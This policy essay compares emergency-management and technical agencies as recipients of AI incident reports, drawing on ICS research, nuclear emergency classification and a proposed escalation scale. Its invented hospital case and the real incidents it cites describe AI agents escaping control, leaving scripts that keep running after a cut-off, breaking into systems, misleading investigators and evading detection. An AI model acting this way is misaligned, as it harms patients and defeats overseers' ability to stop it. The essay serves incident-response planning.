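At 10:20 the executive gets the developer to cut off the billing company's access to the model, and the agents stop. The staff spend the afternoon planning a night of repairs. At 4 p.m., an hour after the planning meeting, more employees lose their accounts. Before the cut-off, the agents had written ordinary computer scripts and scheduled them to run later. The scripts don't need the model, so the cut-off hasn't stopped them.

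The plan for the night is now wrong. Command doesn't have to wait for the next one, because FEMA allows changes before a new written plan when something needs doing at once, and the operations chief can order or approve them. The systems branch starts hunting for scripts that afternoon. For the second period, 7 p.m. to 7 a.m., the objectives become:

1. Keep at least five emergency departments open overnight.
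2. By 11 p.m., find and remove every script that the agents left in the password system.
3. By 5 a.m., restore medicine records at the two largest hospitals from Monday's backups, with pharmacists checking a sample before anyone relies on them.
4. Keep the billing company's access to the model blocked until the unified command agrees to lift the block.

A rested operations chief takes over at 7 p.m. A chain of dialysis clinics that uses the same billing company has been calling all afternoon, and the liaison officer arranges for the chain to get the engineers' list of warning signs. A security firm offers to send 30 volunteers. The logistics chief asks for four and tells the rest to stay home, because FEMA warns that people who arrive without being asked can overburden command.

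In this invented case, ICS did a lot to help the patients but less to stop the agents. The most useful action against the agents was one company's decision, which the hospital might have obtained just as quickly with a 3 a.m. phone call if anyone there had known whom to call. ICS did help with the scripts, because the engineers and the hospital staff were already working together when the lockouts resumed. An invented case can only show how the parts fit together, and there has been only limited research on whether they do in real emergencies.

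### What researchers have found

The evidence on ICS as a universal system is thin and fairly discouraging. Jensen and Thompson (2016) reviewed the research directly concerned with ICS and described it as "scant, but widening". The studies used different methods, but together they suggested that ICS may be of limited usefulness.

One of the more favourable studies of ICS, published in 2001, found that a fire department's rather bureaucratic system could cope with unstable conditions, which many managers at the time believed called for loose, temporary organisations. Commanders built up the structure as they needed it, moved people between roles, and let whoever had the relevant expertise make decisions, even if that person was junior. That is encouraging for the hospital case, where the person who knows which connection to cut may be a 26-year-old engineer. But the firefighters shared years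 of training, and a fire captain has a good idea of when a junior colleague knows better, whereas a hospital administrator has much less basis for choosing between two engineers who disagree.

In *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS*, Buck, Trainor and Aguirre (2006) examined nine disasters that involved FEMA's urban search and rescue task forces, the teams that pull people out of collapsed buildings. They found that ICS was useful for a range of tasks. It worked best when the people using it were already a community, the work was routine for them, and few new groups formed around the response. They concluded that the attempt to make ICS a comprehensive principle of disaster management "probably will not succeed as intended".

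Their conditions are more useful than their overall verdict for judging AI incidents. The medical half of the hospital response meets the conditions reasonably well, since ambulance services and emergency departments work together every day. The systems half meets none of them, because its members had not worked together before that morning, none has handled such an incident before, and new companies and volunteers keep joining.

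Trust between organisations is a related problem. In *From Forest Fires to Hurricane Katrina*, Moynihan compared several crises, including the apparent failure of ICS in 2005, to find the conditions under which ICS succeeds. He treats ICS as a hierarchy laid over a network of organisations that remain independent. In a 2009 follow-up, he found that members contested the authority they were supposed to share, and that trust had to supplement the formal controls. In the hospital case, an organisation chart would not show whether the FBI believed the developer's executive.

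People who disagree about ICS may partly be judging different things. *A literature review and analysis of the incident command system* (2016) attributes the conflicting verdicts to disputes over what ICS is, the scale of the disasters studied, and how well people put it into practice. *The evolution of shortcomings in Incident Command System* adds that the NIMS version simplified the original in several key areas and let important management functions weaken. If so, some poor results may be due to the national version rather than the original system that firefighters built.

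It is hard to know how far to trust this evidence, because nobody can compare the same hurricane with and without ICS. A response that was chaotic under ICS might have been worse under any other system. The studies provide better evidence about which conditions help than about whether ICS is the best choice.

### Where an AI incident may not fit

ICS is designed for managing an incident at a physical scene, with a command post, a perimeter and often a map divided into areas. In the hospital case, the agents could be running anywhere, even though the hospitals' locations are known. ICS can adapt to this by dividing work by function instead of by area, as it did in that case, and by using virtual operations centres. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has already adapted the incident command model to epidemics, which also have no perimeter. The lack of a single scene is a greater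 problem for legal authority, because a county official's powers generally stop at the county line.

Training together also helps responders. FEMA recommends standing teams that meet and practise regularly, and has task books in which people record that they can do each job. Few AI engineers are likely to have had any of this training. The basics would not take long to teach, so a developer could have a dozen employees ready before it needed them. Experience is harder to supply. Fire crews get theirs from thousands of small fires, so an AI response team would need either frequent minor incidents or realistic exercises that someone is willing to fund.

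Speed may be the most serious mismatch. In the hospital case, the staff took most of a day to produce the second plan, and a late discovery spoiled it within an hour. An agent can take an action in seconds, so it could take thousands even in a four-hour period. Wildfires can also spread faster than a 12-hour plan anticipates, but crews act within the objectives they already have instead of waiting for the next meeting. The speed of a response to an agent likewise depends on how much the technical staff may do without asking. At 6 a.m. the unified command could have given the systems branch standing permission to cut any connection that showed signs of an agent, except those that keep patients alive. That would save hours, but it would not help against an agent that moved on before a person noticed it. Stopping such an agent would require an automatic cut-off installed before the incident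 began.

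## The arguments for emergency managers and for technical agencies

The main alternative to sending AI incident reports to emergency managers is sending them to a technical agency, a public body whose staff specialise in the hazard itself. Examples include AI security institutes, cybersecurity agencies and nuclear regulators. California and Illinois chose emergency managers and New York chose a financial regulator, but their legislatures left little record of why. The arguments therefore come mostly from researchers and practitioners, who rarely compare the two kinds of agency directly. Even the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank that has criticised the current laws in detail, asks for a better-equipped Cal OES rather than a different recipient. A state could also split the work between the two, as nuclear emergency plans do.

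### The case for emergency managers

The case for emergency managers starts from how a severe AI incident would look to the people it hurts. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, an essay by someone with five years in emergency humanitarian work, argues that the first signs would probably resemble an ordinary outage or security failure. People might learn only later, or never, that an AI system had played a part. In a press release from the Governor of California (2026), the director of Cal OES said that cyberattacks can disrupt water, power, transport and emergency communications. Cal OES responds to such failures whatever the cause.

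That gives emergency managers an advantage over AI specialists. Suppose four water plants in California's Central Valley lose their control systems at 3 a.m., and an hour later a developer reports that one of its agents has been running on computers it should never have reached. Someone who knows only about the water plants will look for a software fault, while the developer's report alone may be treated as a minor oddity. If the same office receives both reports, a duty officer might connect them within a few hours.

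However, the water plants would call emergency managers even without an AI law. The law adds only the developer's report, which in California can arrive 15 days later, when the plants may already be working again. If an AI emergency looks like any other outage, somebody also has to work out that AI is involved. The essay accepts that accidents, malicious use and cascading failures may need quite different responses. Some serious incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, don't look like emergencies because they cause no outage.

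A small incident in 2026 offers some support to each side. In July, an AI model that the developer Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The incident therefore reached an ordinary public safety agency first, but having the tip for two months did the police little good because they apparently didn't know that an AI model had sent it until Anthropic told them.

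People who favour emergency managers also tend to think that most of the delay in a crisis comes from organisations failing to work together. Computer scientists are no better placed than anyone else to answer the humanitarian essay's questions: who declares an emergency, who speaks to the public, and who keeps governments in touch if the normal lines fail. The essay's model is the humanitarian "cluster" system, which followed a poor international response to the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. In that system, each kind of work, such as shelter, health or telecommunications, has a lead agency chosen in advance, so nobody has to choose one during a disaster.

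Chatham House, a British policy institute, likewise thinks that improvising entirely during an AI crisis would probably take too long, and wants governments to have tools ready in advance. The US think tank CNAS (2025) lists readiness to contain incidents as one of three things the federal government needs, alongside awareness of emerging risks and the ability to adapt policy quickly. Neither argues for emergency managers in particular. Chatham House also wants better channels between technical experts and policymakers, which supports the case for technical agencies equally well.

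The tsunami comparison is weak because everyone agrees on what a tsunami is. Somani and colleagues found no clear consensus on which AI capabilities could lead to a loss of control, or on the best warning signs. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* says that officials have to act without a shared, usable definition of the term. Coordination can't achieve much until someone has diagnosed the problem. None of these works measures how much of the delay in real AI incidents came from poor coordination and how much from slow diagnosis. The better evidence comes from other disasters, including Hurricane Katrina and large cyberattacks.

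A more practical argument is that state emergency agencies already have staff on duty overnight. The essay calls for every government to have an AI contact point that others can reach around the clock. An engineer who discovers at 2 a.m. on a Sunday that an AI agent has escaped human control could call an existing warning desk, whose staff would know how to get the hospitals, the utilities and the governor's office onto one call. Few technical agencies have those contacts, or the years of exercises that make people answer.

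But the state laws make little use of the night desk, since Cal OES takes AI reports through a web portal and a developer facing an imminent danger may call the police instead. The essay also calls for contact points with "authority and expertise", and night desk staff have little authority over AI developers and little expertise about them. A technical agency could hire a night shift, though it would need longer to build the relationships.

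The remaining claim is that emergency managers can borrow the knowledge they lack, as they already do from toxicologists and structural engineers. Cal OES has made a start. California Government Code section 11549.65 directs the agency to analyse, as appropriate, the threats that generative AI poses to critical infrastructure, including those that could cause mass casualties. Michael Chen, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, now works at Cal OES. This is encouraging, but a triage team needs more than one person, and *Trust but Verify* lists the triage of incident information among the choices California still has to make.

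Borrowing expertise works best when an emergency agency's staff can tell that they need it. A fire captain who smells chlorine knows to call a chemist, but a duty officer who reads a short report about an AI agent that took an unexpected route to finish its task may not realise that there is a question to put to an expert. Deciding to call an expert is part of triage, so the generalist has to make that decision alone. A standing rule could avoid this by sending every report to a specialist the same day, but then the specialist would be doing the triage and the emergency agency would mostly be receiving and forwarding reports.

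### The case for technical agencies

The case for technical agencies starts with events that haven't hurt anyone yet. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026), both of the Institute for Law & AI, argue that if companies report only disasters, governments will learn little beyond what is already in the news. They would make the theft of a model or a loss of control reportable even when it did no harm. Beyond that, they would base the duty to report on how much a report would change anyone's understanding of the risks. This would cover surprising behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security. They also want reports on models that a company uses internally but hasn't released, because these are often its most capable models and may run with fewer safeguards.

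Emergency managers often have nothing to do in response to reports like these, because there is nobody to evacuate. The reports are valuable because people can learn from them, much as airlines learn from near misses. US federal agencies have begun to take a similar view. Hoefer describes voluntary guidance from October 2026 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. It also covers near misses, and gives developers channels for sharing information about both with the three agencies.

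Emergency managers do act before anyone is hurt, though, such as when a river is forecast to flood. A hospital that learned of an escaped AI agent skilled at breaking into medical systems could print its patient lists within two days. But it is hard to know which escaped agents justify such preparations, because there is no measure of their danger comparable to a river's height.

Arnold and Llerena also qualify their argument in a way that supports the case for emergency managers. They think only a small subset of the most severe incidents needs a rapid response from law enforcement and others, and that developers could take longer over many of the rest. This is a good reason to have specialists collect and study the harmless events, but it does much less to settle who should be called first when something is already going badly wrong. California and Illinois also exclude most harmless events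 from their reporting duties, so a technical agency that took over receiving reports now would get very little of the material it could use best.

The argument about judgement is stronger. Imagine a report stating that an agent got out of a sealed test environment and onto the internet. Arnold and Llerena list questions, some of them from the researcher Stephen Casper, that would show how much this matters:

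- How hard was the environment to escape from?
- Did the developer's instructions put strong pressure on the agent to behave this way?
- How did the model's safeguards differ from those of the public version?
- How much time and effort did it take to regain control?
- Is any of the harm still going on?

If an AI agent escaped through a security gap that someone had forgotten to close, that is mostly evidence of a careless developer, whereas an escape through a previously unknown software flaw is evidence of a much more capable model. An emergency manager could use a prepared list of questions to ask how an agent escaped, but judging whether the answers are plausible takes experience testing such models.

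The October federal guidance makes another distinction that a generalist might miss. When an outsider tricks an agent into misbehaving, the guidance doesn't class this as primarily a control incident, even though the damage may look the same. The difference would matter during the response, because responders would need to find the attacker after a trick like this but halt the model in a control incident.

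It is less clear that technical agencies can make these judgements well. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposed federal framework, warned that there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, or even models' abilities with chemical and biological weapons. The framework would leave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, to develop the methods later with the companies it would be evaluating.

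Matias and Zhang (2026) add in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that a common way of training models gives them an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimise this. Funding is also a problem, and the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and let it advise senior officials directly.

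So the choice may be between an agency that understands AI incidents imperfectly and one that barely understands them. The difference still matters, because even a specialist who can't determine what happened can notice which questions the developer hasn't answered.

Someone who can't judge an incident report also has to accept the developer's account of what happened. SB 53's whistleblower rules make this worse. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that when employees warn the government about a catastrophic risk that breaks no law, the act protects them only if they go to the Attorney General or a federal authority. Cal OES could therefore have a calm half-page report from the company while the Attorney General has an engineer's alarmed account of the same event. The institute recommends that the two offices work closely together. California's older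 whistleblower law still protects employees who tell Cal OES about a violation, such as a company's failure to report.

Expertise alone wouldn't solve the framing problem. An expert who can't demand the developer's records depends on the developer's account nearly as much as a generalist does. For this reason, Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have investigative powers, and they suggest that outside auditors could carefully gather the facts. Emergency managers can at least call the hospitals to check a claim that none was affected.

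Technical staff may also be closer to the industry they are judging. Of the people who worked on the Carnegie report, Chen went to Cal OES, another writer to Anthropic, and one of the advisers to OpenAI. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025), a proposal for India, warns that a government department might lack expertise and have conflicts of interest, while a private body might not seem neutral. It recommends a specialised technical organisation under some government oversight.

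The last argument for technical agencies concerns authority. Arnold and Llerena warn that if reports sit in a state agency with limited authority, society bears the burden of reporting and gets little of the benefit. They think states often lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy to deal with national security, so they expect the federal government to play the central role in the gravest cases. They are puzzled that some state laws restrict the sharing of information about internal models, because that information is "considerably less useful if locked away in a state agency in Illinois". The institute's whistleblower analysis finds that the gaps extend beyond Cal OES. The Attorney General has no clear mandate unless someone has broken the law, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks.

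This is an argument for giving some office authority, but that office need not be a technical agency. If no office can compel a developer, sending the report to a different one does not constrain the developer any further. A legislature could give the missing powers to emergency managers instead. In November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations for wider incident reporting and for state authority to order an emergency shutdown. Officials consulted Cal OES in writing them, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). That announcement gives the shutdown power to "the state" without naming an office.

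### Who would receive the reports under other proposals

Several organisations proposed AI incident reporting before any of the three state laws existed, and they chose who should receive the reports based on what the reports were for. In 2024, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wanted the UK's technology department to monitor and respond to incidents. The think tank worried that the government had no central picture of AI incidents and might learn of new harms from the news.

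The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, proposed that same year that a single federal coordinator receive reports of dangerous model capabilities and pass each report to the agencies best able to defend against the capability.

The coordinator's job would be close to the one California gave Cal OES. The coordinator would need enough technical knowledge to know who should see a report, and enough standing to make sure they read it. However, its purpose would be to pass reports on, whereas Cal OES may choose whether to forward them.

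Other proposals mainly concern what information to collect. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) argued in 2024 for combining mandatory, voluntary and public reports, and in 2025 they set out what a mandatory report should contain. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, published a common reporting framework in 2025 so that countries could compare incidents. A list of what to report would be equally useful to Cal OES or an AI security institute, so neither proposal helps much in choosing between the two institutions.

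*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) focuses mainly on speed. A company would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, so that the agency could coordinate an emergency containment response if needed. The same agency would also gather information to investigate the incident, and could require all relevant AI companies to improve their security. Those powers would make it look more like a security regulator than like FEMA, although coordinating containment sounds like a job for emergency managers.

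Somani and colleagues support having a reporting system but leave open who should run it, since they don't name one office that should receive the reports. Either side could easily cite them, because they wrote about emergency preparedness and they stress technical gaps. They urge governments to consider mandatory reporting, to set up disclosure channels, and to protect employees who use them. They also want AI developers, AI security institutes and the relevant government departments to coordinate better.

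The 2026 bills in Congress favour the Commerce Department. Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would require developers to report dangerous activity to the Commerce Secretary within seven days of discovering it, and would give the department 48 hours to tell congressional leaders about the most serious incidents, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). A separate House discussion draft would send accident reports to CAISI, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

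The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House, would put an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in charge of the rules. It borrows the states' definition of a critical safety incident but drops the requirement that a theft of model weights or a loss of control injure someone. State attorneys general could opt in to receive certain reports. The act would also override state laws that impose new incident-reporting obligations on developers, according to the bill-tracking service BillTrack50. That could end the reports to Cal OES and IEMA-OHS.

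In October 2026, the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, instead put a senior Pentagon official in charge of designing a process for companies to report breaches and other incidents to federal officials, as Hoefer explains. This decision and the bills don't in themselves give reasons for preferring one agency over another. Congress may prefer the Commerce Department simply because CAISI is already there, and Illinois may have chosen its agency because it already had a duty officer.

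### Where the two sides disagree about the facts

Both sides assume that reports will arrive. There is no official count yet, because Cal OES's first annual report on critical safety incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Europe's experience with a specialist recipient, the EU's AI Office, is not encouraging. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* found that OpenAI did not report one incident in May 2026, and that it has not said whether it told the office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. The institute thinks this may be partly because the scope of the duty is unclear, which would be a problem whichever agency received the reports.

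Companies also have reasons not to report incidents. Hoefer notes that a candid report can be as useful to a plaintiff or a prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Matias and Zhang argue that New York's law gives some actors an incentive to avoid reporting, and they want to make reporting less burdensome. They also point out that when a model's weights are public, its developer can't easily observe what goes wrong with it, so they want reports from companies throughout the supply chain. Employees might report some incidents that companies don't. But California can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower, which is trivial for a firm with revenue above $500 million, although the employee could also sue.

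The two sides disagree about whether generalists can sort the reports that do arrive. A state could test this fairly cheaply. It could collect 50 real or realistic reports, including some that turned out to be serious, and give a group of emergency duty officers and a group of AI specialists an hour each to decide which ones needed action that night. If the duty officers did nearly as well as the specialists with the help of a good checklist, most of the technical side's case would fail. If both groups did badly, the state would learn that getting fuller reports mattered more than changing who read them.

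It is harder to test whether emergency managers speed up coordination, though exercises would help a little. An organiser could run a simulated attack on several hospitals with two similar groups, one led by an emergency agency and the other by a technical agency, and record how long each took to reach the developer, warn other hospitals and agree on a plan. The exercise would show who knows whom to call, but it would be less informative about a real incident, when lawyers might be telling the developer to say as little as possible.

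The disagreement about authority may matter most if California's legislature adopts the shutdown power in the state's November recommendations. *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026) describes the power as applying when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. The choice of who receives incident reports would then matter far more than it does now. Misreading a report mostly wastes time today, but a recipient with that power could mistakenly shut down a system that hospitals depend on or leave a dangerous one running.

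## Splitting the work, as nuclear emergency plans do

A state could use both kinds of agency, with a technical body judging the hazard and the emergency-management agency looking after the public. Emergency planning for American nuclear power plants has worked roughly this way since 1980, following an accident in which both the specialists and the emergency managers struggled.

### Three Mile Island

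At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at a reactor on Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure, but the valve stuck open and let cooling water escape for more than two hours. The staff believed the valve had closed because a light on the control panel had gone out, but the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. A gauge also suggested that the system held too much water, so the staff cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted.

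The plant declared an emergency just before 7 a.m., nearly three hours after the trouble began, and Pennsylvania's emergency agency learned of it within minutes. Almost all of the delay that first morning came from diagnosing the problem rather than coordinating the response.

Coordination failed two days later. A helicopter measured high radiation directly above one of the plant's vents. Officials at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, recommended an evacuation without establishing where the helicopter had taken the reading. A county official warned residents over the radio before the governor's office had sorted out the mistake. The governor later advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave, and more than 100,000 people left. Local evacuation plans only covered five miles, so the counties spent the weekend writing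 new ones for ten and twenty miles. Involving a technical agency didn't guarantee good judgement, since the bad advice came from its specialists.

President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, which reported in October 1979. The Kemeny Commission blamed people and organisations more than equipment, and it recommended better training for plant staff and clearer control rooms. It also recommended that FEMA take charge of federal planning for radiation emergencies, in consultation with the NRC, and that no new plant get an operating licence until FEMA had approved the state's emergency plan. The NRC proposed new rules that December, discussed them with state and local officials, utilities and the public at four regional workshops in January 1980, and issued the final version later that year.

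### From a gauge reading to an evacuation

The NRC's *Emergency Classification* defines four classes of emergency at a nuclear plant:

| Class | What has happened | What the declaration starts |
|---|---|---|
| Notification of Unusual Event | Something could reduce the plant's safety, or points to a security threat | Staff stand ready and follow set procedures |
| Alert | Safety has fallen substantially, or could | Emergency staff get ready, and outside authorities receive current information |
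| Site Area Emergency | Functions that protect the public have suffered major failures, or probably will | Response centres open, monitoring teams go out, and evacuation staff go to their posts |
| General Emergency | The core has suffered substantial damage or soon will, or staff have lost physical control of the plant | Planned measures to protect the public begin |

Emergency action levels are conditions, agreed in advance, that determine which emergency class applies once someone observes them. Many are instrument readings, such as a temperature or a radiation level. Under the NRC's rules, the company that runs the plant must agree on the first set with state and local governments, get the NRC's approval, and then review the levels with those governments every year. A county emergency manager can therefore ask basic questions about reactors years before an emergency, when there is time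 to answer them.

*Emergency Planning for Nuclear Power Plants*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), a US advocacy group, gives the example of a plant that loses its power supplies one after another. Losing the last backup source raises the emergency to a Site Area Emergency, and a prolonged loss of all power raises it to a General Emergency. The most serious condition always determines the class, so a plant with four conditions at the lowest class and one at Site Area Emergency is in a Site Area Emergency.

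Nuclear plants must report emergencies quickly. According to the NRC's *Emergency Action Levels*, a chapter from a 2012 training manual, plant staff have 15 minutes from the first indications to classify the event, and the shift manager in the control room makes the declaration. The plant then has another 15 minutes to tell the state and county, and must tell the NRC as soon as possible, within an hour of the declaration. The state and county, which can evacuate a town, may therefore hear 45 minutes before the NRC does. California gives an AI developer 15 days to tell Cal OES about most incidents, compared with the half-hour a nuclear plant has to tell the state.

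Responsibility divides at the plant's boundary. Inside the plant, the company's engineers try to save the reactor. As more staff arrive, the job of classifying the emergency and calling the authorities moves from the control room to a technical support centre and then to a separate operations facility, which may be miles away. The NRC coordinates the federal technical response. In a General Emergency or a terrorist attack, the Department of Homeland Security takes over as federal lead, and the NRC continues to give technical support.

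Outside the boundary, state and local governments protect the public. The NRC's *Nuclear Facility Response* explains that the plant must recommend sheltering or evacuation to these governments within 15 minutes of declaring a General Emergency. They make the decision, but they don't have to work out what a damaged core might do. Residents need to know even less. GOHSEP's *Nuclear Emergency Classification Levels*, a public guide from Louisiana's emergency agency, requires no action from them at the two lowest classes.

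Every two years, the plant and the governments around it practise their emergency plans in a full exercise. FEMA grades the response outside the plant boundary and the NRC grades the response inside it. The grades matter because, under federal regulations (eCFR), the NRC relies on FEMA's findings about state and local plans when it decides whether to license a plant. If preparations around an operating plant are inadequate, the NRC can shut the reactor down until they are adequate.

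It is harder to say how well the split would work in a disaster, because the United States has had so few nuclear emergencies that most of the evidence comes from exercises and minor events. Plants declared 29 Unusual Events and three Alerts in 2013, and nothing more serious, according to UCS's *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #47*. No plant has declared a General Emergency since the present criteria came in after Three Mile Island, according to *Emergency Preparedness at Nuclear Plants* from NEI, the industry's trade body.

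The rules may also loosen soon. In 2026 the NRC proposed letting every type of reactor use "performance-based" emergency planning, in which a plant shows it can achieve certain results instead of following detailed requirements. According to UCS's *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes*, the NRC recently eliminated its Office of Nuclear Security and Incident Response.

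### The nuclear specialists at IEMA-OHS

One of the two emergency agencies named in the AI laws, Illinois's IEMA-OHS, already has its own nuclear experts. Illinois has 11 operating reactors, more than any other state. It created a Department of Nuclear Safety in 1980 and merged it into the state emergency agency in 2003. The agency's nuclear engineers and radiation specialists receive data directly from the reactors' computers and run their own radiation detectors around the plants, so they can check an owner's account of an emergency against evidence the owner didn't select.

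Illinois is good evidence that an emergency agency can have serious technical staff, but weaker evidence that an agency can build such a team from nothing, because the state merged in a department that was already more than 20 years old. Reactor owners pay fees towards the nuclear programme, and large AI developers will likewise pay fees under SB 315. Hiring an AI team would probably be harder than hiring one for reactors, since AI developers pay very well and the subject changes every few months.

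### Testing escalation rules on real AI incidents

The part of the nuclear system that AI most obviously lacks is a set of agreed conditions for raising the alarm. The closest attempt comes from Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, who wanted to know when one country should call on others. A state faces a similar problem when a technical agency has to decide whether to wake the emergency managers. The researchers studied SB 53, the EU's rules and incident systems in fields such as public health and banking, and arrived at eight criteria, which an assessor works through in order:

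1. Was AI a causal factor?
2. Is the AI system in scope?
3. Has an immediate trigger occurred?
4. Is the incident part of a wider pattern?
5. Has it caused a recognised kind of harm, and is the harm severe?
6. Does stopping or responding to its spread across borders need international coordination?
7. Will irreversible harm have consequences in other countries?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a danger elsewhere?

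The answers lead to one of three outcomes: escalate, send an alert, or discard.

The third criterion works like a nuclear emergency action level. It covers expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; the theft of a dangerous model's weights when nobody has confirmed containment; and a developer that lacks "confirmed ability" to correct or shut down its system. Any one of these meets the criterion, even if nobody has been hurt. The word "confirmed" is useful because a developer that doesn't know whether it can stop its system has to answer as if it can't. Under the three state laws, by contrast, a theft of weights or a loss of control counts only after it has injured or killed someone.

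The researchers then tried the criteria on ten real incidents:

- **Escalated (five):** state-sponsored hackers using Anthropic's coding agent for espionage; mass production of sexualised deepfakes with Grok, a chatbot made by xAI; psychological harm to chatbot users; a Russian influence campaign; and Russian-linked disinformation planted online for AI models to learn from.
- **Alert (two):** an exposed database holding about 1.5 million access tokens for a platform for AI agents, and an agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer for rejecting its code.
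- **Discarded (three):** an alleged ricin plot in India where AI's role was unknown; the Israeli military's AI targeting systems; and a school shooting in Canada by someone whose violent chats OpenAI had flagged but allegedly not reported to the authorities.

The criteria worked best on distinct events with a clear cause, such as the espionage campaign, and badly on harm that builds up slowly. OpenAI had estimated that about 560,000 people a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania while using ChatGPT, but the case reached only level 3 of 5 on the severity scale, whose upper levels describe more tangible losses. The framework escalated the case because ChatGPT has users in many countries. That will remain true, so the framework would keep escalating the same problem indefinitely. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which expect a certain amount of fraud and raise the alarm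 when losses exceed a set limit.

The paper is also inconsistent about some of its results. In one passage, the deepfakes passed the severity test once the assessors had counted all the images together, but in another, neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm passed, and both escalated because they crossed borders. The second criterion officially excludes no field, yet the researchers discarded the military case because of a military exclusion, even though they thought it might be the most severe of the ten. The people who designed the criteria had this much trouble applying them without a deadline, so a duty officer with 15 minutes would need much simpler ones.

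The immediate triggers are the simplest part and would be the most useful to a state, but they got little testing. None of the ten incidents involved the theft of model weights. The closest case to a loss of control was the agent that attacked the maintainer, and nobody had identified its operator or the model behind it. That case might have been rated higher under a literal reading of the question about whether anyone had confirmed they could shut the system down, but the researchers classed it only as an alert.

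The Canadian case shows why a state couldn't simply adopt criteria written for governments to use with each other. The framework excluded the case because AI hadn't caused the shooting. That is a sensible reason not to call a foreign government, but the local police would still have wanted to know.

### An illustrative four-level scale for AI

The scale below illustrates how the nuclear approach might look for AI. No government or developer uses it, and the time limits are guesses. Any one trigger is enough to reach a level, and the highest level reached applies.

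| Level | Observable trigger | Who hears, and how soon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An agent got around one of its developer's controls, but engineers stopped it and found nothing still running | The technical agency, within 72 hours |
| 2 | An agent has reached computers that neither the developer nor its customer controls, or someone has stolen the weights of a model that the developer's own tests rate as dangerous | The technical agency, within an hour; it calls the emergency-management agency if preparations could help |
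| 3 | Network records show an agent still active 15 minutes after the developer ordered it to stop, or an agent has broken into the systems of a hospital, utility or emergency call centre | Both agencies, within 15 minutes |
| 4 | An essential service has failed or people have been hurt, and nobody can confirm that the AI system and every program it left behind have stopped; or a model has given expert-level help with a mass-casualty weapon to someone the police haven't found | Both agencies and the FBI, within 15 minutes, with the developer's advice on protecting the public |

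At Three Mile Island, a control-room light showed that a valve had been sent the command to close, not whether it had closed. A "stop command sent" message on a developer's screen has the same weakness, so the Level 3 trigger uses network records instead.

Above Level 2, the agencies would divide the work much as nuclear emergency plans do. The technical agency would help the developer stop the system and would judge whether it had stopped. The emergency-management agency would warn hospitals and utilities, find replacement staff and equipment, and keep the public informed. The developer would have to say what potential victims should do, such as disconnecting a particular billing program, just as a nuclear plant recommends sheltering or evacuation. Emergency managers could act on that advice without understanding the model.

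In the invented hospital case, the billing agents would have triggered Level 3 soon after 2 a.m., when they broke into the system that manages staff passwords. By 4 a.m., when ambulances were going elsewhere, the incident would have been at Level 4. It would have stayed there after the developer cut off the model at 10:20, because nobody had yet checked for leftover programs. The scripts that locked out more staff that afternoon would then have been less of a surprise. All of this depends on someone connecting the lockouts to an AI agent. The hospital's night staff would have seen the lockouts first, and the developer might not have known for hours.

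### Thresholds, self-reporting and geography

AI triggers could be facts that somebody can check, as some nuclear triggers are, even though there is no agreed gauge of how far out of control an AI system is. Under one of the NRC's sample action levels, a plant declares a General Emergency when attackers have taken over equipment and the staff can no longer operate what they need to keep the plant safe. The condition isn't met if the staff can run that equipment from somewhere else. Under another, the plant declares an Alert when the NRC confirms that a large aircraft threatening the plant is less than 30 minutes away.

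Such triggers would still be less reliable for AI, because nobody can predict what an escaped agent will do next as confidently as engineers can predict what happens to a reactor that loses its cooling. Gomez and colleagues add that advanced AI systems, unlike reactors, may adapt to avoid detection. Cautious thresholds would cause more false alarms, and a duty desk can sort only a limited number. A state could start with a few triggers and adjust them each year, although it would learn slowly if serious incidents were rare.

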